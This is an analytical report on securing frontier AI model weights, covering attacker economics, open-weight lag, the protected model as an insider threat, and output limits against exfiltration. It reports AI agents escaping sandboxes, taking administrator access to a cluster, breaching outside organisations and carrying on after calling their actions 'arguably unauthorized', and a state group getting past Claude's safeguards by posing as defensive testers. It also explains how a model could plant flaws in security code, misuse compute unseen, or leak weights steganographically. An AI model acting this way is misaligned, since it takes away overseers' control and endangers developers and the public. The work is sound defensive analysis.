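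The attacker described in the draft standard has also changed little since 2024. It is still an operation comparable to 1,000 people with up to $1 billion, although developers are supposed to reach the level in 2028 or 2029. One requirement does rise as public technology advances, because the attackers' expertise must be "years ahead of the public state of the art". If anyone could download a model that finds flaws better than today's best specialists, an expert would have to be better still to qualify.

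### How much a state gains

The most detailed attempt to estimate what AI adds to different attackers gives some support to the claim that top states gain little. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by OC5 operations, and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine cases, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm. OC5 espionage was one of the two exceptions, because small decreases in several factors combined into a large fall in expected harm. The paper estimates that even an AI able to solve every task in its two test sets would make these spies no more likely to succeed than the AI of 2025 does.

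However, the espionage estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers asked to answer as five imaginary experts. The study's nine human experts assessed only one case, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, and the model supplied the estimates for all the others. In the ransomware case, which had estimates from both, the humans' estimates of the increase in harm were much larger than the model's, in places by more than a factor of ten. Part of the decrease for OC5 was a statistical effect, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline figures had. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The study also predates Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

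AISI's tests of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did not fill the gap either. They measured what the models could do alone, but according to Help Net Security, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI thought a person steering the agent could improve the results, and a state would have many such people.

The best-documented case suggests that AI helps states mostly by increasing the volume of their attacks. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) says the group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose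 the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it. In one typical sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

The group did not need exceptional skill for this. It used mostly freely available security tools, and Anthropic attributes the campaign's reach to how the operators coordinated them rather than to technical invention. The model often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so people had to check its results. All of this comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used and which could see only their use of Claude. If the account is accurate, a state group that could have hired more hackers used AI to attack many targets at once with few people.

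### A state operation at a criminal's price

Volume and cost matter even if no attacker becomes more skilled than today's best state teams. A standard state operation, which RAND calls OC4, has 100 specialists working for a year, or 200,000 hours of expert work at 2,000 hours each. A crime syndicate of ten people could supply a tenth of that. It would need AI agents for the other 180,000 hours, which is about the same split between people and AI as in the campaign that Anthropic described.

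GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy network cost about $11 an hour. If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of an expert's, as a slightly superhuman model would ensure for most tasks, the syndicate would pay

180,000 × $11 ≈ $2 million.

That is twice the $1 million that RAND allows a syndicate for one operation. It would fit the budget if the agents did twice as much per hour at the same price. An improvement of this size can come quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about 60% less than GPT-6 Astra's, and OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra only three months before AISI published the results.

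The table shows how such a fall in price could affect a developer. It uses invented numbers of groups, with 20 states and agencies that can already mount the operation and 200 criminal groups that could raise $1 million. It also assumes that one group in ten tries to steal the developer's weights each year and that each attempt has a 5% chance of success.

| | Only states can afford it | Criminal groups can too |
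|---|---|---|
| Groups able to try | 20 | 220 |
| Attempts on the developer per year | 2 | 22 |
| Chance that at least one succeeds | 10% | 68% |

The last row follows from 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10 and 1 − 0.95²² ≈ 0.68. To bring the yearly risk back to 10%, the developer would have to cut each attempt's chance of success about tenfold, from 5% to just under 0.5%, even though no single attacker is better than before. RAND's feasibility scores don't capture this because they apply to a single operation, though RAND noted that the overall chance of a successful attack rises if many operations are likely.

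The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which probably exaggerates the increase. If the 5% mostly reflects doubt about whether the defence has a fatal flaw that any competent group would find, 22 attempts are not much more dangerous than two. Criminals may also prefer victims who pay quickly, since a thief of model weights has to find a buyer or the computing power to run the model. Murray and colleagues found no clear sign that AI would lead ransomware groups to attack larger firms. In their model, it drew more groups into attacks on small firms, while the number attacking large ones hardly rose. The $2 million also buys only labour, so the syndicate still couldn't intercept communications at a national level, and a court could still jail its members.

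Even so, newcomers probably save more than established powers do. A leading state has already paid for its tools and infrastructure, so, as RAND pointed out, one more attack costs it much less than the full price. A group starting from nothing has to pay for everything, and cheap AI labour reduces that cost. Nevo likewise expects AI models to strengthen attackers with fewer resources. Anthropic similarly concluded from the 2025 campaign that smaller and less experienced groups may now be able to mount attacks on this scale.

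A developer with SL5 protection should be able to resist a large number of OC4 operations, so cheaper OC4 operations mainly threaten developers at lower levels. The greater concern for SL5 is that more states could afford something close to an OC5 operation. A thousand people work 4 million hours in two years, which would cost about $44 million at the same hourly rate. RAND cites allegations that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. The labour for an OC5-sized attack would cost about a tenth of the lower figure, though money alone would not buy the access that the top powers have developed over decades.

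The value of the target could increase the danger further. The late-2024 reading of SL5 as an 80 to 90% chance of holding for two years came with a warning that attacks of unprecedented effort might follow soon after SL5 first became necessary. The reasoning is that a model able to speed up AI research tenfold would be worth more to a rival state than anything it has tried to steal before. OC5 describes top-priority operations as experts knew them in 2024, and a state might spend far more than that to steal such a model. Protection above SL5 might then be necessary within about a year. Both this warning and the critic's reply that state-proof security does not exist suggest that a developer could not stop at SL5.

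The original argument supports only a narrower claim. If security measures stopped the best state operations by a wide margin, they would probably also stop a single outside group with a slightly superhuman model. But they might not keep the total risk as low once many groups had such a model.

### Who would have the model first

The developer that trains the first slightly superhuman model will have it before any outsider does, unless someone steals it. Other leading developers would probably have one next, perhaps soon after. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month. AISI counts both among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished AISI's 32-step simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same count as the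 first version of Mythos Preview.

Everyone else gets comparable abilities when a developer publishes the weights of a model that has them. Anyone can then run the open-weight model on private machines, where no company can monitor or ban the user. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long this takes by matching each open model with an older closed model of similar performance. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about level with closed models four months older on 70 short tasks and with one nearly seven months older on the simulated networks. The open models AISI tested through most of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind.

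Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months on offensive cyber tasks, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag for AI abilities in general at four to eight months.

The lag could be longer at the capability level that matters most here. AISI warned that its July figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have been due between August and November 2026. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was the best open model so far but was far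 behind the leading American models at turning flaws into working attacks. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop such attacks.

Restricting access to the strongest models might lengthen the lag. The lag is so short partly because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones, and cites an estimate that the difference in computing power alone would put them 13 months behind. It attributes much of the gap between those two figures to distillation. A developer that kept a slightly superhuman model for internal use would deny its rivals those answers. It would still have to prevent theft, because anyone who stole the weights would have the model immediately.

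Attackers can also use a commercial model before an equally good open one is available. The group behind the 2025 campaign used Anthropic's commercial service and got past the safeguards by pretending to do defensive testing. Because the model ran on Anthropic's servers, the company could see the group's activity, and it banned their accounts over ten days as it found them. Anthropic could not have done this to a group running its own copy of an equally good open model.

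Rivals that already have an equal model have less reason to steal one, but they may still attack. Thiergart argued in 2025 that when two countries are evenly matched, each gains more from sabotaging the other's AI research, and that other states with strong cyber forces would still have their own reasons to attack.

### What a lead of some months is worth

The main reason for optimism is the developer's head start. The developer can use the new model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before outsiders have anything comparable, and AISI describes the time by which open-weight models lag behind as preparation time for defenders. The developer should also stay ahead, with a better model by the time outsiders have today's best one.

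One can estimate how much better. AISI's measure of the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months as of February 2026. At that rate, a lead of 4 months corresponds to tasks 1.8 times as long, and a lead of 7 months to tasks 2.8 times as long:

2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8.

By Lyptus Research's figures, the lag and the doubling time are both 5.7 months, so the defender's model can handle tasks twice as long as the attacker's can. The newest models have outpaced AISI's trend, which would make each month of lead a larger advantage.

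An attacker can make up for a gap of this size by spending more. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. Multiplying the budget by five thus multiplied the task length by 3.4, more than a seven-month lead does. Open models may gain less from a larger budget, but they are cheap to run. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open models, compared with $85 for the closed models they came closest to. The defender can increase its budget too, but it has to search everything it owns because the attacker needs only one usable way in.

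Defenders are also slower to use new tools. Nevo points out that attackers can quickly use a new tool against existing weaknesses, while defenders often need evaluations, approvals and coordination before they can change a critical system. If a developer took three months to act on what its model found, a lead of 4 to 7 months would shrink to 1 to 4 months.

One month is useful for repairing software, and four may be enough to change who has access to what. Neither is long enough to construct a secure building or design a new chip. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is about as long as the whole lead. That assumes the developer has spent the preceding years working on the facilities and hardware.

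## The protected model as an attacker inside

A developer that builds a slightly superhuman model before anyone else will want to use it straight away. The model will write software, run experiments and look for flaws on the same computers the developer is trying to protect. If the model itself is the attacker, a lead of some months over outsiders doesn't help, because the model already has access to those computers.

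An outside thief has to break in, find the weights, copy them and get them out, whereas a model already runs on the machines whose AI chips hold its weights. It doesn't control those machines. The developer gives it text and gets text back, and a separate program carries out any commands in that text, usually in a sandbox, which is an isolated virtual machine. The model can reach its weights only by getting from the sandbox to the machines that hold them. But it often has login credentials, because its tasks require them, and it writes code that the developer later uses.

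*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that models working in US government agencies already fit the official definition of an insider risk, which requires authorised access and actions that can do damage, "wittingly or unwittingly". The models have authorised access, in some cases to classified networks. In experiments, models have also sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights, though the memo cautions that such behaviour does not necessarily carry over to real use.

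The usual ways of managing people don't work on a model, so for a developer the memo goes too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Employers vet applicants by checking their past jobs, debts and foreign contacts, none of which a model has. The threat of prison, which deters many people, doesn't deter a model. A company can fire one employee and keep the rest, but all copies of a model have the same weights, so any reason to distrust one copy applies to the others.

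Testing is the nearest substitute for vetting. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether the models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Such tests are less informative if a model can tell it is being tested.

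Outsiders can also turn a model against its developer. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) looks at AI in terms of personnel security and points out that AI systems vary in trustworthiness, as people do, and can cause harm, especially if outsiders subvert them. An outsider doesn't need to bribe or threaten a model and might only have to plant instructions in a document it reads.

A slightly superhuman model would be a far more dangerous insider than the human insiders RAND places in its OC3 category. It would have an insider's access and more skill than a state's best hacking team, and it could run as thousands of copies. However, it could not act physically on its own, and the developer could monitor it far more closely than it could monitor a human spy.

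### Recording, withholding and stopping

A developer can record every word a model reads and writes, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. No employer has a comparable record of its staff. Reading it all would be difficult, however. If 30,000 agents each wrote 10,000 words a day, the developer would need 2,500 full-time readers, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours, to get through the 300 million words. In practice, other models have to do most of the reading. A weaker model may not understand what a slightly superhuman one is doing, and another copy of the same model may have the same faults.

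A developer can also give each copy only the access its current task needs and start each task with an empty memory, whereas employees remember what they saw in their last job and talk to colleagues. The draft SL5 standard applies this idea to automated research. Thiergart and colleagues would run experiments written by AI in confined environments with few privileges, outside the weight enclaves, which are small, isolated zones and the only places that hold unencrypted weights. But withholding access makes a model less useful, and competition pushes developers to grant more.

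Finally, a developer can stop a model immediately, without a notice period or a court order. But someone has to notice the problem first, and people must still be able to switch off the computers. If a model does much of a company's security work, switching it off also stops that work, possibly in the middle of an attack.

### Theft, self-exfiltration and unauthorised use

Three outcomes are easy to confuse, because the same break-in could lead to any of them.

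| Outcome | Who brings it about | Where the weights end up | Do limits on outgoing data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by others | Outsiders, or staff working for them | With the thief | Yes |
| Self-exfiltration | The model | Outside the place meant to hold them | Yes |
| Unauthorised use of the developer's computers | The model | Still inside the data centre | No |

Someone who steals a model will pay to run the copy, but a model that exfiltrates itself may have nobody to do that, and its copy does nothing until it has enough chips to run on. A model that misuses computers inside its developer's data centre already has some of the best hardware in the world and electricity that the developer pays for.

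Suppose a developer lets a model run training experiments on a cluster of 10,000 chips. The model misuses its permissions to reserve 2% of them under the name of a routine job, and starts more copies of itself there. If a copy needs 16 chips, the 200 chips can run 12 copies day and night, with nobody reading what they write. They could tamper with the training data for the next model or look for further access. The weights only move from one machine to another in the same building, so instruments on the outgoing lines would show nothing unusual. At most, staff would see a slightly busier cluster. (The figures are invented.)

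The developer could still shut these copies off, which it couldn't do with stolen weights, but only as long as it can find them and still controls the means of shutting them off.

### AI 2027's forecast

Dean divides unauthorised use into two degrees. In partial subversion, an AI controls enough computing power to run unmonitored work, and people either don't know or can't regain control without shutting the computers down entirely. In full subversion, the AI controls a whole cluster, including the means of switching it on and off, so people would have to alter the hardware to stop it. Dean counts any copy of the AI stored outside the intended servers as self-exfiltration, so a copy on a laptop in the company's own office would count.

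In April 2025 Dean forecast how likely the leading American company's best internal model would be to succeed at each of these.

| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial subversion | 1% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Full subversion | Under 1% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Self-exfiltration | Under 1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |

These forecasts are for a scenario of very rapid progress, and they concern whether a model would succeed if it tried, not whether it would try. The August 2027 column is the closest to a slightly superhuman attacker. Dean forecast a hacking horizon of 400 hours for that month and 200,000 hours for December, which would be far more than slightly superhuman.

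The numbers come from a poll of ten people at a security workshop in January 2025. They estimated how capable an AI doing research in an SL4 data centre would have to be to take control of its own server, and to copy itself out. They put the first at the ability to do tasks that take a top team 271 days, and the second at 303 days, so they thought the two about equally hard.

Dean's table separates them because he assumes that companies will protect the weights much better by then. On the poll's numbers, the leading Chinese company's model of December 2027 would have about a 50% chance of self-exfiltration. Dean lowers this to 10% because he expects the company to have reached SL5, the highest level of security, for its weights. He leaves the model's chance of partial subversion at 50%, so he expects SL5 weight security to do little about misuse inside the data centre. Nobody has data to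 check this, but one would expect it of defences designed to keep a file from leaving.

### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began when OpenAI models escaped their sandboxes during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that the models gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The sandboxes could reach a shared internal service with an internet connection, and the tests ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

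A security alert led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. By then 54 days had passed since an agent first got unintended internet access, almost the full two months that Dean's security levels allow for a theft of weights. One OpenAI team had seen forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related failure in early July did not know how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's ability to record everything was its great advantage over its models, but it was of little use until somebody understood the records.

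Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during security tests, some of them as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. The company blamed failures in the testing environment. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reports that security specialists think organisations also need stronger operational controls.

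On 20 September, an agent escaped its restrictions during a training run at OpenAI, this time reaching an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run. The problem is therefore not limited to security tests, in which developers ask a model to attack something.

More disclosures followed, many of them about older events. Fried and Sabin report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) that in September OpenAI introduced an internal process for reporting such problems. Later that month the company disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) covers cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", but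 discovered and disclosed them only months afterwards.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office says the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times during tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. Anthropic's disclosure offers some support for this, as does an October statement by the AI company Cohere that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had tried to send a file from an isolated test to a server in Beijing.

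The July incident came close to partial subversion, for which Dean had given a 1% chance as late as December 2026. The agents had administrator access to a cluster, and for weeks OpenAI didn't understand what they were doing on its internal systems. But once it did, it could stop them, which suggests that people had not lost the ability to regain control. The incident doesn't refute Dean's forecast, because the safeguards were deliberately weak and he doesn't specify how many attempts his percentages cover. Hundreds of agents took part, and if 1% applied to each of 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 63%.

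### Poor configuration or intent

Much of this has an innocent explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to their test, and quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The test made matters worse because its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves during the attack. On this reading, a badly isolated system, an almost impossible test and very persistent software are enough to explain the attack, without supposing that a model wanted to escape. Better configuration and fairer tests would then solve most of the problem.

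The explanation is probably right about the goal, but the agents' written reasoning makes them look less innocent than Fortune's account does. OpenAI found that some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on. It also found that more elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded it. If so, better isolation would have limited the damage but left the tendency to cheat in place.

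A security breach by a model has to count as a breach whatever the motive. If an agent takes over a cluster to cheat on a test, a spy or a later model with worse aims could use the same weakness. Weights copied to an outside server cannot be recalled, even if they got there by accident. Developers also cannot wait to establish a model's intent, because nobody has a reliable way to do so. Official definitions of insider risk leave out motive for people too, because careless employees can do as much harm as disloyal ones.

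Motive does matter for predicting what the next attack will look like. A model with aims of its own would have more reason to hide its work than one trying to raise a test score. OpenAI took weeks to recognise the problem, and a deliberate attacker might go unnoticed for longer.

### Do defences against states also work against the model?

The draft SL5 standard has one short paragraph on the protected model as an attacker. In it, Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned or compromised models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out, as "a distinct form of insider threat", and argue that defences against them substantially overlap with those against states. Version 0.1 contains no measures specific to misaligned models, though later versions will probably add some.

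The claim is strongest for isolation. An air gap blocks a model as well as a foreign agency, and a physical limit on how much data can leave a weight enclave applies no matter who sends it. The agents in July could not have reached Hugging Face from a network with no outside connection. They might still have taken control of OpenAI's research cluster, because that attack stayed inside the company.

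Weight enclaves also partly protect against misuse inside the data centre. Only machines in an enclave hold usable weights, so a model that took over machines elsewhere could not start copies of itself on them, as in the example of the 200 chips. It would have to send requests to the enclave, where the developer can count them. However, the draft lets AI-written experiments run outside the enclaves without full human review, because automated research would otherwise be very slow. A model could still misuse those machines for other work, such as training a smaller model.

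The overlap is also mostly one-way, because guards, shielded rooms and staff checks, which make up a large part of the draft standard, do little against a model that is already inside. Detection also carries over poorly, because an intruder often stands out by doing things that no employee has reason to do, while a developer may ask its model to probe for weaknesses every day. According to the Californian complaint, as reported by Infobae, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI on 27 June that something was searching for flaws inside the test environment, and the company assumed this was part of the test.

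The claim fails where the developer relies on the model to build or repair the defences. The model's help clearly improves security against a state, because it finds flaws that people have missed, but with each repair the model could also fix one flaw and leave another that looks like an ordinary mistake. The draft standard requires testing and a cryptographic signature for all code in an enclave, but a signature only proves that the code is what somebody approved, so the enclave will still run flawed code if the reviewers missed the flaw. Dean gives this as one reason for leaving a 10% chance of self-exfiltration even at SL5, and expects that models may eventually write most of the security code that developers run.

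How much review helps depends on what the reviewers make of the flaws they find. Suppose they catch 80% of planted flaws. A model that plants one then has a 20% chance of getting it through. If the reviewers recognise a planted flaw as deliberate, they can withdraw the model after the first one they catch. If they take it for a slip, they correct it and carry on, and the model can try again. After ten tries, the chance that at least one flaw has survived is

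1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

A developer could keep the model away from its defences altogether. The developer would then lose the main benefit of its lead over outsiders, and its staff would have to find by hand the flaws that attackers' models will soon be able to find. Alternatively, the developer could let the model report flaws while people, or a different model, write the repairs. Reports are easier to check than repairs, but no test can show that the model has reported every flaw it found, and it could exploit any it left out.

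## Isolation and limits on outgoing data

A developer that can't be sure it has found every flaw can still limit what an attacker gains by exploiting one. If the only connection out of the protected zone is slow enough, the weights would take years to pass through it. An attacker who took over every computer inside could choose what to send over that connection but couldn't make it faster.

Such a limit becomes more valuable as attackers improve, because most other defences become weaker, while a cable that can carry at most three megabits a second carries no more for a better attacker. Suppose SL5's eight independent layers were all software and an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each. The chance of getting through all eight would be about 0.4% (0.5⁸). For a better attacker with a 90% chance at each layer, it would be 43% (0.9⁸).

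A limit on outgoing data has to be built into the hardware to work. A network switch can also cap traffic, but it runs software, so an attacker who takes it over can raise the cap. Governments already use stricter physical restrictions. The security manual of the GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, describes diodes, which let network traffic through in only one direction. A diode that only let data in would stop all theft over the network, but nobody outside could then read the model's answers. The developer therefore needs to let data out, but slowly. Ryan Greenblatt proposed a way to do this in Redwood Research's 2024 *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which relies on the large size of model weights.

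### The layout of an SL5 site

In the draft SL5 standard, a limit on outgoing data is the last barrier around the weights. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft's 43 controls as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what else SL5 requires. They wrote it mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more from using its best models internally than from offering them to customers.

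The outermost barrier is the building. Every computer with a network path to the protected models is in a "red zone" built to the standards US intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell with radio shielding, and there are no windows unless safety codes require them. Separate power conditioning keeps outsiders from learning anything through the electricity supply. All equipment is wired, and staff remove or disable any wireless components.

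The network inside the red zones has no connection to the outside world. It can span several sites, such as a data centre and a distant office, as long as every site meets the same rules. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. Anything from outside, including training data, first goes to a physically separate staging area for screening.

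All work that needs direct access to the weights happens in weight enclaves within this network, including training, running the model and studying its internal workings. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Its computers stand in shielded racks that reduce escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power, partly because an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying the electromagnetic signals its hardware gives off.

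At the boundary of each enclave, hardware limits how much data can leave per second. Results and answers go out within this limit, and anything larger has to leave on encrypted drives. The limit works even if nobody notices an attempted theft. However, Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. They say that a developer needs other controls if this isn't true.

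### How slow is slow enough

The time a thief needs follows from a simple formula:

time to leak = size of the weights after compression ÷ outgoing rate the attacker can use unnoticed.

Take weights of 2 terabytes and the two months in Dean's definition of a security level. Sixty days contain 5,184,000 seconds, so the thief needs

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 386 kilobytes a second,

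or 3.1 megabits a second, which is less than one high-definition video stream usually takes. If the thief can first compress the weights fourfold, about 0.8 megabits a second is enough. A developer that wants to be safe for two years instead of two months has to set the limit at about a twelfth of these rates.

How far a thief can compress the weights therefore matters as much as the cable's capacity. Companies compress models to run them cheaply, so they need the compressed model to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 1.15 bits per parameter, then trained it further on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the data used to train the original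 model. The repaired model lost only 1.6% accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test. Random weights given the same extra training did no better than guessing, so the compressed file must have preserved most of the model's knowledge.

Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is nearer 14-fold. They also suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters might shrink 160-fold, but their evidence for this is weaker, because they base it on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and didn't test whether the model still works. If a developer already stores its weights at 8 bits per parameter, compressing them to 1.15 bits shrinks them only sevenfold.

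Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model. Planning for 16-fold compression would still be prudent, since larger models seem to compress better and a slightly superhuman attacker might find better methods than people have. Such an attacker couldn't exceed the cable's capacity but could reduce the amount of data to send. At 16-fold compression, a thief could get the 2 terabytes out in two months at 193 kilobits a second.

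### Models with paying customers

A commercial model has to send answers to its customers, so the limit on outgoing data can't be lower than the rate at which those answers are sent. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives 10 pages of 500 words a day, which is 30 kilobytes at six bytes per word. A million such users receive 30 gigabytes a day, or 347 kilobytes a second. That is 90% of the rate needed to send out 2 terabytes of uncompressed weights in two months.

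The table shows the highest limit on outgoing data that keeps 2 terabytes of weights inside for two months or two years, and how many users a developer could serve under that limit.

| Compression by the thief | Limit for two months (kilobits/s) | Text users served | Limit for two years (kilobits/s) | Text users served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,086 | 1,100,000 | 254 | 91,000 |
| 4-fold | 772 | 280,000 | 63 | 23,000 |
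| 16-fold | 193 | 69,000 | 16 | 5,700 |
| 100-fold | 31 | 11,000 | 2.5 | 900 |

A service with 100 million users sends out 3 terabytes of text a day, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would have the uncompressed weights in 16 hours. Images would add more capacity, since a one-megabyte image holds more data than a month of one user's text.

Estimates of real traffic also indicate that the assumption behind the SL5 limit probably fails for a large public service. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) puts OpenAI's output at roughly 1 terabyte of text a day and the size of a frontier model at about the same, so a limit alone would delay theft of the weights by one day. The traffic figure looks low. It starts from a trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. At 2 bytes per token, if half the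 tokens are output and OpenAI has four times as much traffic, the total is about 4 terabytes. A reader's estimate of 1 to 10 terabytes per data centre, for both daily output and model size, is compatible with either figure. A commenter on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* also thinks it reasonably likely that a company's normal outflow is on the same scale as its best model's weights.

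A developer has to set its limit on outgoing data high enough for its busiest hour. If traffic at that hour is twice the average, half of the day's capacity is unused, and a thief could use that half without slowing down any customer. Somebody would notice a thief who used the whole limit, because there would be no room for the customers' answers. To detect a thief who used only the spare capacity, the developer would have to compare the amount of data leaving with the amount its customers should have received.

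Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also suggest compressing the answers before they leave, so that the developer can set a lower limit. They used a language model to predict each next word, which compressed real chatbot conversations to between a fifth and a tenth of their size without losing any information. With the limit lowered to match, a theft that would have taken one day would take 5 to 10. If a model also rewrites its answers as briefly as possible, this rises to about 20 days on mathematics and coding problems. In their most extreme scheme, a weaker model outside asks the protected model ten yes-or-no questions, and only the ten answers cross the boundary. This could extend the time to 250 days if it always worked. On harder tests, however, it closed only 7 to 38% of the gap between the two models, and they say it isn't ready for use.

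A thief can also compress the weights, so the effect on the time needed to steal them depends only on the ratio of the two compression factors. If a developer compresses its answers tenfold and a thief compresses the weights 16-fold, a theft that would have taken one day takes about 15 hours.

### Checking that answers are genuine

If the developer inspects all outgoing traffic, an attacker can no longer send weights openly through spare capacity and has to hide them inside ordinary answers, which is called steganography. A language model writes one token at a time, and often several different tokens would fit. An attacker who controls the server can write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and customers will notice nothing odd. The attacker then collects the answers through his own accounts.

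Brown and colleagues calculate the leak rate in this case by multiplying the output per account, the number of accounts the thief controls and the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. With 100,000 accounts that each receive 30 kilobytes a day, a tenth of it usable, the thief gets 300 megabytes a day. The number of accounts and the usable share are invented. At that rate, the full 2 terabytes would take 18 years, but 16-fold compression would cut this to 417 days. If the developer has a 0.1% chance of discovering the theft each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.1% to about 66%.

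Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking that each answer is what the model would have written. The computer chooses among likely tokens using random numbers derived from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same answer. The developer fixes the seeds in advance and repeats a request on a separate, trusted server. If the two answers differ, someone may have tampered with the original. Checking takes less computing time than writing, because a model can process a finished text three to ten times faster than it can produce one.

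The check can't be exact because chips round numbers slightly differently, so two uncompromised servers sometimes output different tokens when two tokens are almost tied. An attacker can hide data in these differences. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues found that their method cut an attacker's capacity to send hidden data to less than 0.5% of the original, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1 terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

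The thief would also have to buy the answers that carry the weights out. Without any checks, leaking a 1-terabyte model this way would cost $11 million, assuming about 17.6 bits per token and $25 per million tokens. These assumptions come from a reader of *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter*, who arrived at $1.4 million by counting a terabyte as a trillion bits instead of a trillion bytes. A check that cuts the data each answer can carry to 0.5% would multiply the price by 200, to $2.3 billion, more than twice the budget of an OC5 operation. Compressing the model 16-fold would lower this to about $140 million, which a state could pay.

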